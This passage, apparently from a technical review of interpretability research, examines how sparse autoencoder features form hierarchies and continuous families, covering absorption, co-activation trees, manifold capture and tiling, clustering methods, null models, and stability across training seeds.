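The study covered six SAE designs, including two "Matryoshka" designs and matching pursuit. One Matryoshka design nests dictionaries, so the first 96 features must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 288, and so on. The other nests levels of sparsity, so the 64 strongest features must reconstruct the input, then the 128 strongest, and so on. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones did not.

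The remaining designs were the standard TopK SAE, an SAE with a different sparsity penalty for each group of features, and an SAE with a fixed tree of 361 parents, each with 16 children. The table gives averages over three training seeds for SAEs trained on CLIP.

| SAE design | Features in the hierarchy | Children per parent | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 13.4 | 80 |
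| Grouped penalties | 974 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | 0 |
| Fixed tree | 6,137 | 16.0 | 0 |

Only nested sparsity levels produced a hierarchy with many features below the second level. Some of that depth comes from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features in this hierarchy had a sibling with a Jaccard overlap above 0.5, so the two fired together on more than half of the images that activated either. Specificity increased clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all after that. A deep tree is therefore weak evidence that the model has many levels of abstraction.

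Grandien and colleagues found similar patterns with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that handles both images and text. They concluded that the difficulties come mainly from how people train SAEs, not from the models.

The model still affects what the families mean. Grandien and colleagues attribute the "pool" family to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for swimming pools and billiards. Building a hierarchy from DINOv2 could test this explanation, because DINOv2 was trained without text and there is no obvious reason its features would group billiards tables with swimming pools.

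Another family had "birds" at the top and chickens below it, with roosters, hens and eggs below those. Its one odd member was angels, presumably included because of their wings. Two other families were failures, with no clear shared meaning. In one, the parent responded to birds against an open sky, but some of its children responded to images of the moon and plants. The other, labelled "moroccan", contained features that responded to placeholder graphics.

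### Hard and soft absorption

In hard absorption, the parent doesn't fire at all when the child does. A threshold of 0.9 removes most affected pairs before anyone can measure them, so the remaining links understate hard absorption. The standard TopK hierarchy included only about a third of the dictionary's features. Some of the missing features may have no relatives, and others may have lost their parent through absorption.

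Grandien and colleagues also identified a soft form, in which the parent still fires but weakens as the child strengthens. "Tennis" might have an activation of 5 in an image where "tennis racket" is at 2, but only 1 in an image where "tennis racket" is at 6. Both images count equally as co-activations. In every hierarchical SAE design, many families had a parent that weakened as its strongest child strengthened, although the average correlation was positive.

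Soft absorption can become hard absorption if researchers ignore weak activations. In the tennis example, a cutoff of 1.5, like the one Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2, would remove "tennis" from the second image, so the parent would look absent where its child is clearest.

Nested dictionaries can reduce absorption during training. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the early features must reconstruct the input without the later ones, so the later ones can't take over their roles. The paper finds less absorption over a wide range of model sizes and sparsity levels. However, reducing absorption doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, the features from nested dictionaries were mostly abstract, and children were no more specific than expected by chance.

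Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, measured how absorption changes with dictionary size. They trained a hierarchical SAE, or HSAE, on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with ordinary SAEs of the same sizes. These figures convert their benchmark scores so that higher values mean more absorption:

| Dictionary size | Ordinary SAE | HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 4,096 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
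| 8,192 | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 16,384 | 15.6% | 7.8% |

Absorption rises steeply with dictionary size in both cases, but the HSAE halves it at the two largest sizes. A co-activation tree built from a large ordinary dictionary therefore tends to miss more parent–child links than one built from a small dictionary, even though the large one has more specific features to link to parents.

### Why firing together is not enough

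*Tree SAE* argues that even perfect co-activation can produce false parents. The usual condition, which it calls activation coverage, requires the parent to be active on nearly all the tokens where the child is. In one of the paper's SAEs for GPT-2, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of most of the rarer, interpretable features.

Frequency alone can't explain this, because an independent feature that fires on 20% of tokens would have a coverage of only 0.2. Some dependence must link the hub to the rarer features. The design of the SAE may contribute, since it stops a child from firing unless its assigned parent is active. Raising the threshold to 0.9 or even 0.99 would not remove the hub.

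A feature can be a false parent without firing very often. Another feature responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Its children based on coverage included sensible features for more specific expressions of time, but also one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only weakly active on those political words.

Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighted score would not detect this error, because it weights each position by how strongly the child feature is active there, regardless of how strongly the parent is active. If the time feature is weakly active on every political word, the score is still 1.

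*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. For each proposed child, the researchers train a linear probe to detect the tokens that activate it, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true concept. The pair's score is

$$S=\min\left(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent. A high score requires both directions to point towards the concept. The political feature fails because the direction of the time feature contributes little to it.

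The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage. For the child feature "Monday", a feature that fires on word parts such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe better than the real parent did. This word-part feature has a similar direction but isn't a broader concept. Coverage is needed to rule out parents that are too narrow, and reconstruction to rule out unrelated ones.

These results also help explain why clusters of decoder directions can miss parents. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between parent and child was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary one. Random directions in GPT-2 would average about 0.029. Some of these pairs are surely false, but a decoder cosine threshold of 0.5 would miss nearly all the real ones. O'Neill and colleagues also found no meaningful clusters in their decoder directions, even though their co-activation data contained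 families.

### Trees learned in training and trees added afterwards

Instead of searching a finished dictionary for parents, an SAE can learn them as it trains. The HSAE has four dictionaries, from 2,048 to 16,384 features. Each feature can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary, and training adds a penalty when the parent's output differs from the sum of its children's:

$$\Big\|f_p(x)-\sum_{c}f_c(x)\Big\|^2$$

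Here $f_p(x)$ and $f_c(x)$ are the vectors that the parent and each child contribute to the reconstruction. Training also occasionally replaces the parent's output with the children's outputs. Every 5,000 steps, the program assigns each child to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, leaving the least similar 20% of children without a parent.

Luo and colleagues compared the learned tree with one added afterwards to four separately trained SAEs, using the same rule to choose parents. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which they studied most, the parent was active on 77% of the tokens where its child was active in the learned tree, and 66% in the added one. The figures were 75% and 65% in an earlier layer, and 80% and 73% in a later one. In Qwen3 4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%.

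Both kinds of tree do much better than chance, because the average parent fires on 0.6% to 2.4% of tokens, depending on its dictionary. But even the average learned link is well below the 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues required.

Some of the learned tree's advantage follows directly from its training, which rewards parents and children for matching. Luo and colleagues therefore also used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge from examples whether one feature in each of 5,000 pairs was a more specific version of the other. The learned tree's pairs passed this test more often. Training did not use these judgments, so they are stronger evidence of a real improvement in meaning.

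Some features are better left without a parent. Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent's activity disagreed with that of its children, counting the children as active if any one of them was. This error was 36.1 for the added tree and 21.3 for the HSAE. The HSAE's error rose to 24.0 when every feature had to have a parent, and to 22.8 when parents could have at most two children. Ordinary dendrograms impose both restrictions, since they include every item and usually merge two groups at a time.

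*Tree SAE* compares learned links with links found afterwards by coverage more directly, because it tests both on the same features. A link passed if the parent and child were both among the five features closest to the probe's direction for the child's concept. Learned links passed only slightly more often than links found by coverage, and both did much better than coverage applied to other SAEs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training better features rather than from recording the links between them. However, the test favours Tree SAE, because its training encourages features to meet the reconstruction condition.

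A learned tree also makes co-activation less useful as evidence. In a Tree SAE, a child can't fire without its assigned parent, so perfect coverage is built into the SAE rather than discovered in GPT-2. In the fixed-tree design that Grandien and colleagues studied, parents and children consistently fired together, but the children were usually less coherent than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

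## Families that are continuous curves

A concept such as temperature has no broad parent feature and no natural place to divide it. An SAE may cover the range with many features, each responding to a short stretch and similar to the next. A chain then describes the family correctly, which is the strongest argument for single linkage.

### Nine features along an arc

Suppose nine temperature features, from freezing to scorching, have decoder directions in one plane, each 20 degrees from the next. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.94, and the two ends have a cosine of −0.94. The dictionary also has a compact family of three features, with cosines of 0.90 among themselves and 0 with every temperature feature. Dividing the twelve features into two groups gives:

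| Method | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | All nine temperature features | The compact family |
| Complete linkage | Part of the arc and the compact family | The rest of the arc |
| k-means | Four temperature features and the compact family | The other five |

Complete linkage splits the arc because keeping it whole would put two features with a cosine of −0.94 in one group. It merges part of the arc with the unrelated compact family instead, since no cosine between the two is below 0. k-means minimises the total squared distance from the group centres, which is 4.95 for its division and 5.52 for the correct one. Average linkage ends in a tie because the last two pieces of the arc have a mean cosine of 0 with each other, the same as with the compact family, so a tiny change decides the result.

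As with the seven-point circle, the single-linkage dendrogram doesn't show the order of the features, but the links of the spanning tree do.

Bhalla and colleagues give a general condition under which linking works for an SAE whose features are points on the curves instead of directions. Suppose every feature lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its curve, every point on a curve has a feature within $\varepsilon$, and different curves are at least $\delta$ apart. Then any linking threshold between $2\varepsilon$ and $\delta-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly one connected component per curve.

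This is because when a point moves along a curve and its nearest feature changes, the old and new features are both within $\varepsilon$ of that point, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Features on different curves are at least $\delta-2\varepsilon$ apart and stay unlinked. Other methods have similar guarantees. *Statistical analysis of a hierarchical clustering algorithm with outliers* (2022) cites proofs that spectral clustering also works once the groups are far enough apart.

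The guarantee fails when several concepts are active at once, because each point then represents one combination, such as a particular temperature in a particular month. Ordinary SAEs avoid this by adding directions together, but those directions don't have to lie along the curve.

### Capture and tiling

Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface a manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' definition, an SAE captures a manifold $M$ if one small, fixed set of features $S$ reconstructs every point on it to within an error $\varepsilon$:

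$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } M$$

The set may have no more features than the space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a flat circle. They prove that capture follows from three conditions:

- Some set of $k$ features spans exactly the $k$-dimensional space that contains the manifold.
- No two decoder directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine of $1/(2k-1)$ or more.
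- The reconstruction error is low.

The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the activations, not a trained encoder. For a circle, the second condition requires every cosine to be below 1/3, so a cosine threshold of 0.5 would not group the features of a captured circle. Single linkage on decoder directions can find a continuous family only if the SAE has failed to capture it compactly.

The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling shattering if the features hardly overlap, and dilution if they overlap heavily but no small set covers the whole manifold.

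Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why an SAE might tile. If a concept fills $d$ dimensions but the SAE can use only $k<d$ features for it at a time, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the activation vector and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With one active feature, covering a circle to within 10% takes 16 directions if activations can be negative, and covering it to within 5% takes 32. Once $k$ reaches $d$, two directions are enough for a circle.

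Even then, the penalty on total activity favours extra directions, for the same reason it favoured "red triangle" in the toy dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the concept's space lowers the best achievable loss, as long as the penalty is not too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

Experiments with trained SAEs have had more mixed results. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of features shared the circle. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about twice as many features as dimensions.

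For a circle, that means four features, probably one for each end of two axes. The cosines between them would be 0 or −1, so they would not form a chain. The theorem assumes the best possible activations, and a trained encoder may be unable to use extra directions when intensity varies.

Engels and colleagues saw varying intensity in real circles, but their SAEs still had separate features for different days, so the toy result isn't conclusive. Michaud and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, where features' nearest neighbours were closer than chance would predict, but few were extremely close. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. When the researchers checked these in one SAE, every such neighbour was dead, never firing in over 250 million tokens. This is evidence against long, densely packed chains in Gemma, but not against chains with wider gaps between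 features.

### Curves in artificial data and in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested their account on 48 artificial manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied the number of active features from 3 to 25. As that number increased, the SAEs first shattered the manifolds, then captured them, and then diluted them.

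Reconstruction from a small set of features was best with about 4 active features, while the statistical grouping described below was clearest with about 8 to 16. The second range is easier to explain because four of these manifolds together fill 10 or 11 dimensions on average.

They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 and 66,000 features. For concepts such as temperature, age, colour and years, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions. The researchers conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

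Some features for years respond to a decade, while others respond to a final digit and fire once every ten years. A feature for years ending in 7 has no single place in the sequence, so a correct family of year features would not form a simple line.

To group such features, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each feature has a value $s_i$ of 1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the model gives each pattern of firing the probability

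$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires, so frequency alone doesn't create a hub. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relationship between two features, given all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. The method groups features by the coupling's absolute value, so it can join two temperature features that never fire on the same token.

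Detecting that two features fire together less often than chance takes a lot of text. If each fires on 0.1% of tokens, they would fire together by chance only about once in a million tokens, so never seeing them fire together in a small sample is weak evidence.

On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and suggested a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to several things and blur the statistics. They also found that decoder directions matched only weakly across SAEs, while activations along a given manifold matched strongly. This supports the idea that a continuous family can be more stable than its members.

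### Learning a group as one unit

If one concept needs several directions, an SAE could learn them together. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE divides its decoder into groups of directions and switches whole groups on or off. On GPT-2, it had 4,096 groups of six directions. They compared it with three ordinary designs that had the same total number of directions:

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
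|---|---|---|
| Absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The second row tests whether up to six directions, chosen because they detect a family such as weekdays, also distinguish which weekday is present. The gain suggests that a group contains information that an ordinary SAE spreads over more features.

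In Mistral 7B, one group arranged the months in a complete ring. On prompts that called for a month name, removing that group's component cut the probability of one from 86% to 41%, while removing a weekday group's component left it at 85%. But one GPT-2 group contained days, months, years and seasons in separate regions, so a learned group can also combine several families.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on artificial manifolds. Three designs with grouped directions recovered 93–97% of each manifold's variance, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The paper also applied grouped directions to the image model InceptionV1 and found that its well-known curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous manifold.

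### What the decoder clusters show

Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for shared dimensions in the decoder clusters of ordinary SAEs. They formed the clusters using connected components at a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral 7B and spectral clustering for GPT-2. For each cluster of more than three features, they counted how many principal dimensions (perpendicular axes of greatest variation) it took to cover 80% of the variance. The median cluster had 1.67 features per dimension in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2.

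They interpret this as low-dimensional structure spread over several features. Simple calculations for known arrangements give a useful comparison:

| Arrangement | Features per dimension |
|---|---|
| All features equally similar to one another | 1.25–1.5 |
| Long chain with cosines of 0.5 between neighbours and 0 otherwise | About 2.1 |
| The nine temperature features | 9 |

The Mistral median is barely above the value for features with no shared shape beyond their common direction. The GPT-2 median is close to the value for a chain that enters a new dimension at almost every step, as a chaining artifact might. The medians therefore don't show that typical clusters are curves, although some clusters well above the median could be.

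A low ratio doesn't rule out a curve either. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line of text. They found ten features that each respond to a different range of character counts, with about two active at a time. The features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions cover 95% of their variance. Ten features in six dimensions is a ratio of 1.67, the same as the Mistral median, although the two calculations differ.

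This family is the best example of a real chain. The cosine similarity between decoder directions is high for neighbours, negative for features further apart, and positive again for those further still. Complete linkage would have trouble grouping such a family. The model also uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional space harmed its predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and replacing one count with another in that space changed whether it predicted a break.

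### Telling a curve from a bridge

If a chain represents a range, the order of its features should match their order on some quantity measured outside the clustering, such as the temperature at which each one fires most strongly. Researchers should choose the quantity in advance, because almost any short sequence will match some quantity. The probability of features falling into the right order by chance, in either direction, is one in 12 for four features and one in 181,440 for nine.

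Features should be less dense along a false bridge than in the groups it joins, just as the links to G are weaker than those within ABC and DEF. *Cluster Trees on Manifolds* (2013) shows that the accuracy of robust single linkage can depend on the dimension of the manifold rather than that of the surrounding space, so a curve in 768 dimensions is easier to cluster accurately than the earlier figures for GPT-2 suggest. But ten features are very few for estimating density, and a real curve may have gaps where the training text had few examples.

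Removing G splits its group at a cut of 0.5. Removing any one temperature feature leaves a gap of at most 40 degrees, or a cosine of 0.77, so the arc stays whole. If only four features covered the arc, each 50 degrees from the next, removing either of the middle two would split it. The number of features whose removal splits the group therefore matters. A thinly covered arc splits when any feature except the two at the ends is removed, while two dense groups joined by a false bridge split only when a feature at the bridge is removed. Near-copies should be removed together, since a copy of G would keep its group connected.

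If the group is a continuous family, the activations reconstructed from its features should fill a low-dimensional shape, including the part around the doubtful link. Two separate clouds with one feature between them would suggest that the feature is a bridge. But the weekday circle has gaps too, so separate clouds don't rule out a family with a meaningful order.

### A bridge made by the word "fox"

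*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, contains a likely example of a bridge. The paper covers Gemma 2 2B's features with small overlapping neighbourhoods and links neighbourhoods that share a feature. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, and the nearest neighbour was a feature for "wolf". A chain could therefore run from wild animals to television news. As with "pool" and "side", the features do share a word, but that doesn't make the whole group one concept.

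Suppose the direction for "fox" lies halfway between an animal direction and a news direction that are at right angles to each other. Its cosine with each is 0.71, as high as for many links within real families, so the density test could miss the bridge. The removal test would detect it unless the SAE also had features for "foxes" or "Fox" that connected the same two directions.

The order test should fail, because no single quantity increases from wolves through foxes to news channels. The shape test should also help, since texts about animals and texts about the channel would form separate clouds. It may work less well in early layers, where little context has been processed to separate the meanings.

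Other chains are harder to judge. Yan and colleagues found one neighbourhood containing "sugar", "honey" and "bee", which connects food to animals. They also found a path from computer science to mathematics, which they present as evidence of how the model relates the two fields. Any two features in a connected component have a path between them, so this interpretation needs an independent test, such as whether texts along the path become steadily more mathematical.

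### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have run the shape test most often. Engels and colleagues scored clusters by the shape of their reconstructed activations, and Bhalla and colleagues checked whether a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in each group.

Gurnee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on order. They chose their ten features because the features responded smoothly to character count, which partly built in the order of the activations. That choice did not build in the matching pattern in the decoder directions or the effect on line breaks. Dalili and Mahdavi similarly found the months in calendar order within one group. For their steering test, they kept examples of "May" and "March" only where the words were dates. This was sensible, but it means the test doesn't show how the month group responds to the words' other meanings.

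Lim and colleagues clustered whole dictionaries by density with HDBSCAN, but they didn't test for a dip in density at individual links. None of these studies reports removing features one at a time and clustering again, although this needs no new text or training. A standard graph algorithm can find, in a single pass, every feature whose removal would split a component.

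## Tests that separate families from artifacts

Removing one feature or checking the order of a chain tests a single suspicious group. Clustering a whole dictionary can return hundreds of groups, so researchers also need tests they can apply to all of them. They can compare the groups with those found in artificial data, change the clustering method, retrain the SAE from another seed, or look for evidence the clustering did not use.

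### Comparison with data that contain no families

*Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) shows the dendrograms that several linkage rules produce for points scattered uniformly inside a circle. The points contain no clusters, but every rule still returns a tree. Researchers should therefore check whether the groups found in the real data are larger or tighter than those found in perhaps 100 null-model datasets clustered with the same settings.

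For co-activation, the simplest null model shuffles each feature's activations across tokens independently. Each feature still fires as often as before, but features now fire together only by chance. This reveals false parents that conditional probability can create, because a hub unrelated to its children will have a similar star of children in the shuffled data.

Simple shuffling also changes things that it should preserve. In a TopK SAE, every token has the same number of active features, but after shuffling, some tokens have more than others. Swapping activations in pairs avoids this. If feature $i$ fires on token 1 but not token 2, and feature $j$ fires on token 2 but not token 1, moving $i$'s activation to token 2 and $j$'s to token 1 preserves both how often each feature fires and how many features are active on each token. Features also tend to fire in bursts, which shuffling breaks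 up. Shifting all of a feature's activations along the text by the same random amount keeps the bursts, but not the number of active features on each token.

For decoder directions, the researcher can draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and scale them to length 1. This baseline is stricter than evenly spread directions because it preserves how unevenly the real directions spread across axes. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Li and colleagues found that the spread along the 100 strongest axes falls roughly as the axis's rank to the power −0.47. If this held for all 2,304 axes, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions would rise from 0.021 to about 0.029, and the cosine threshold at which 16,000 random directions form a giant component would rise from about 0.08 to 0.11.

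A covariance-matched null model can be too strict for very large families, though this hardly matters for a family of ten. Thousands of similar features affect the covariance that the null model matches, so the null model reproduces part of the family it is supposed to lack.

If a researcher tests 814 groups and accepts each one that beats 95% of comparable null groups, about 41 would pass by chance even if none were real. It is safer to record the best group from each artificial dataset and require a group from the real data to beat 95% of those.

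Li and colleagues tested whether their co-activation groups matched the decoder directions better than chance. They counted co-activations in blocks of text from 50,000 documents and used five measures: Jaccard overlap, phi, the overlap coefficient, the Dice score and the simple matching coefficient. The Dice score is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap, so it ranks pairs in the same order as $J$ and would give the same single-linkage groups. The simple matching coefficient is the fraction of blocks on which two features are both active or both silent, so two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of blocks would score 0.98.

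They then used spectral clustering to divide the features into a few large "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third lobe mostly split the English features into those active on short messages or dialogue and those active on long scientific papers.

The researchers compared these lobes with clusters based on the cosine similarity of the features' decoder directions. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 on average for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The match was 954 standard deviations above the level they found after shuffling the cosine-based labels. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random, evenly spread directions.

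These figures rule out chance, but they don't show that the match is close. Chance agreement varies very little across 16,000 features, so even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above it. If both methods split the features into two equal groups, they could reach 954 standard deviations by agreeing on only about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. Each lobe contains thousands of features, so agreement on the lobes is weak evidence that a family of ten features is real.

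Li and colleagues used a covariance-matched distribution in a separate analysis to measure how clustered the whole dictionary was. They concluded that it was strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers, but according to the caption to their plot, the clustering score is lower in those layers, which would mean the opposite. A single score for the dictionary also can't be used to tell which groups are real.

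### Changing the clustering method

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. It counts the pairs of items that each grouping puts together:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{n_{12}-E}{\frac12(n_1+n_2)-E},\qquad E=\frac{n_1n_2}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, $n_{12}$ is the number that both put together, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. $E$ is the value of $n_{12}$ expected by chance. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and unrelated groupings average 0.

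At a cut of 0.5, single linkage divides features A to F into ABC and DEF, which puts six pairs together. Complete linkage gives AB, C, DE and F, which puts together two pairs that single linkage also puts together. With 15 pairs, $E$ is 6 × 2/15 = 0.8, so the ARI is (2 − 0.8)/(4 − 0.8) = 0.375. When the bridging feature G is added, single linkage puts all 21 pairs together and complete linkage puts three together, so $E$ rises to 3 and the ARI falls to 0.

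The ARI corrects for chance, unlike a raw percentage such as the 94.3% agreement in the driving study. But it can be low even when two methods don't contradict each other. In the example without G, every complete-linkage group lies inside a single-linkage group, and the methods disagree only about where to stop merging.

Large groups also dominate the index, because a group of 200 features contains 19,900 pairs while a family of ten contains 45. A better way to test one family is to find the most similar group in the other clustering and calculate the share of their combined members that belongs to both.

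No published study appears to have run single, average and complete linkage and a non-tree method on the same SAE features and scored them all the same way. The closest is *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025), which clustered GPT-2 features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and turned the clusters into subspaces (sets of directions in the model's activation space).

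One study tried connected components with eight limits on the number of neighbours and 21 similarity thresholds. Only 16 configurations gave between 5 and 200 clusters in every layer tested. None of the 16 produced a usable set of 5 to 50 subspaces, mainly because they returned a few big clusters and many tiny ones. Spectral clustering produced 13 usable configurations.

This is direct evidence that chaining can be a practical problem for SAE features. It doesn't show that the small components were meaningless, because Huang and Hahn wanted to divide the whole space and ignored clusters of three or fewer features. A method that divides a dictionary poorly can still find a few good families.

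Testing whether clusters are stable under small changes in the data can't replace a comparison between methods. *Stable network inference in high-dimensional graphical model using single-linkage* (2024) compared five linkage rules on artificial data, breast cancer data and share prices. Single linkage's results changed least when the data changed slightly, which fits its continuity. But a method that always put everything in one group would be even more stable.

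The Leiden algorithm is a common alternative to trees. It divides a network into groups, moving items between them and merging or splitting them to improve a quality score. One such score, modularity, compares the number of links within groups with the number expected if links were placed at random but each item kept the same number of links.

Suppose two groups of ten features are fully linked internally, and one link joins them. Single linkage would merge them at that link's level. If the network contains nothing else, it has 91 links, and 45.5 of them would be expected between the groups by chance. There is only one, so modularity is higher when the groups stay separate. But if the same groups belong to a network of 5,000 links, only 0.83 links would be expected between them. The single link exceeds that, so merging the groups raises modularity. Leiden can use other scores that don't depend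 on network size in this way.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, clustered SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B with Leiden. They measured similarity by normalised mutual information, which is high when one feature's activity helps predict the other's. They linked the top 1% of pairs and kept communities of at least four features, leaving 814 clusters. Connected components would probably have failed at this density, because even with only 10,000 features, linking the top 1% of pairs gives each feature about 100 links on average, far more than random links need to form a giant component.

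The researchers then used feature clusters to predict how training would change the model. The training data contained pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. If a cluster was more active in the preferred responses, they predicted that it would become more active in the model's own responses after training. Their predictions matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9. This suggests that the clusters are useful, but a comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much of this accuracy depends on the clustering.

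Methods that don't build trees can also return chains. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues linked features from different layers and grouped them using the Leiden algorithm with modularity. Simple communities were often long chains with one feature per layer, and the features in a chain responded most strongly to many of the same tokens. This makes sense because a concept can persist as the model processes a text. In the communities they illustrated, features in the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the method didn't use cosine similarity to group them.

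*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses several clustering methods and a null model. It applies three versions of Leiden and another community-detection method, InfoMap, to networks of correlated activations from the language model OLMo 3 7B, both before and after training. The same design would work for SAE features, although these networks don't contain them.

### Changing the training seed

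Retraining an SAE from a different seed tests whether a family depends on the random initialisation. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the small language model Pythia 70M. The table compares their results with those of two earlier studies. All three studies counted two features as a match only if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well.

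| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Active features per token | SAEs trained | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | not compared here | 2 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 96 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64 | 3 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 128 | 3 | 56% in both other runs |
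| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 256 | 3 | 3% in both other runs |

The collapse at 256 active features has more than one cause. Only 21% of the features fired often enough to analyse, and even among those, only about 16% recurred. A family may therefore disappear from such an unstable SAE because of poor training settings.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues also found that features with close neighbours were more likely to recur. They measured each feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When they compared one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the higher average about 82% of the time in Pythia and 70% in GPT-2. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an SAE could divide a crowded region in many ways.

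This result is encouraging for compact families, whose members have close neighbours by definition. It also suggests that a lone bridge through a sparse region would often disappear in a second SAE. But the study matched individual features, and a group of stable features can still split if the links between them change.

In the same study, the researchers built a null model by randomly rotating one SAE's decoder directions. This kept all the similarities within that SAE but destroyed its relationship to the other one, and no feature then had a match above 0.7. Rotation would suit a test of families because the rotated SAE would keep exactly the same clusters, so any remaining matches would be due to chance.

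To test a family, a researcher could cluster both SAEs with the same settings, match their features, and look for a group in the second SAE that contains most of the matched members. Some members will probably be missing. If each member of a ten-feature family had a 75% chance of recurring, which is the average rate in GPT-2, seven or eight would recur on average. At the 30% rate in Llama 3 8B, only about three would.

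When individual features don't match, the researcher can compare the tokens on which at least one member of each group fires. The researcher can also compare the spaces that the groups span, but this is useful only if the spaces are small. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2's unstable features share a region across seeds, but that region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the full space, so it could contain many different families.

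Group membership can also seem unstable within a single SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, such as "yellow shovel" for "shovel", and checked which features remained active on the noun. The models had between 270 million and 27 billion parameters.

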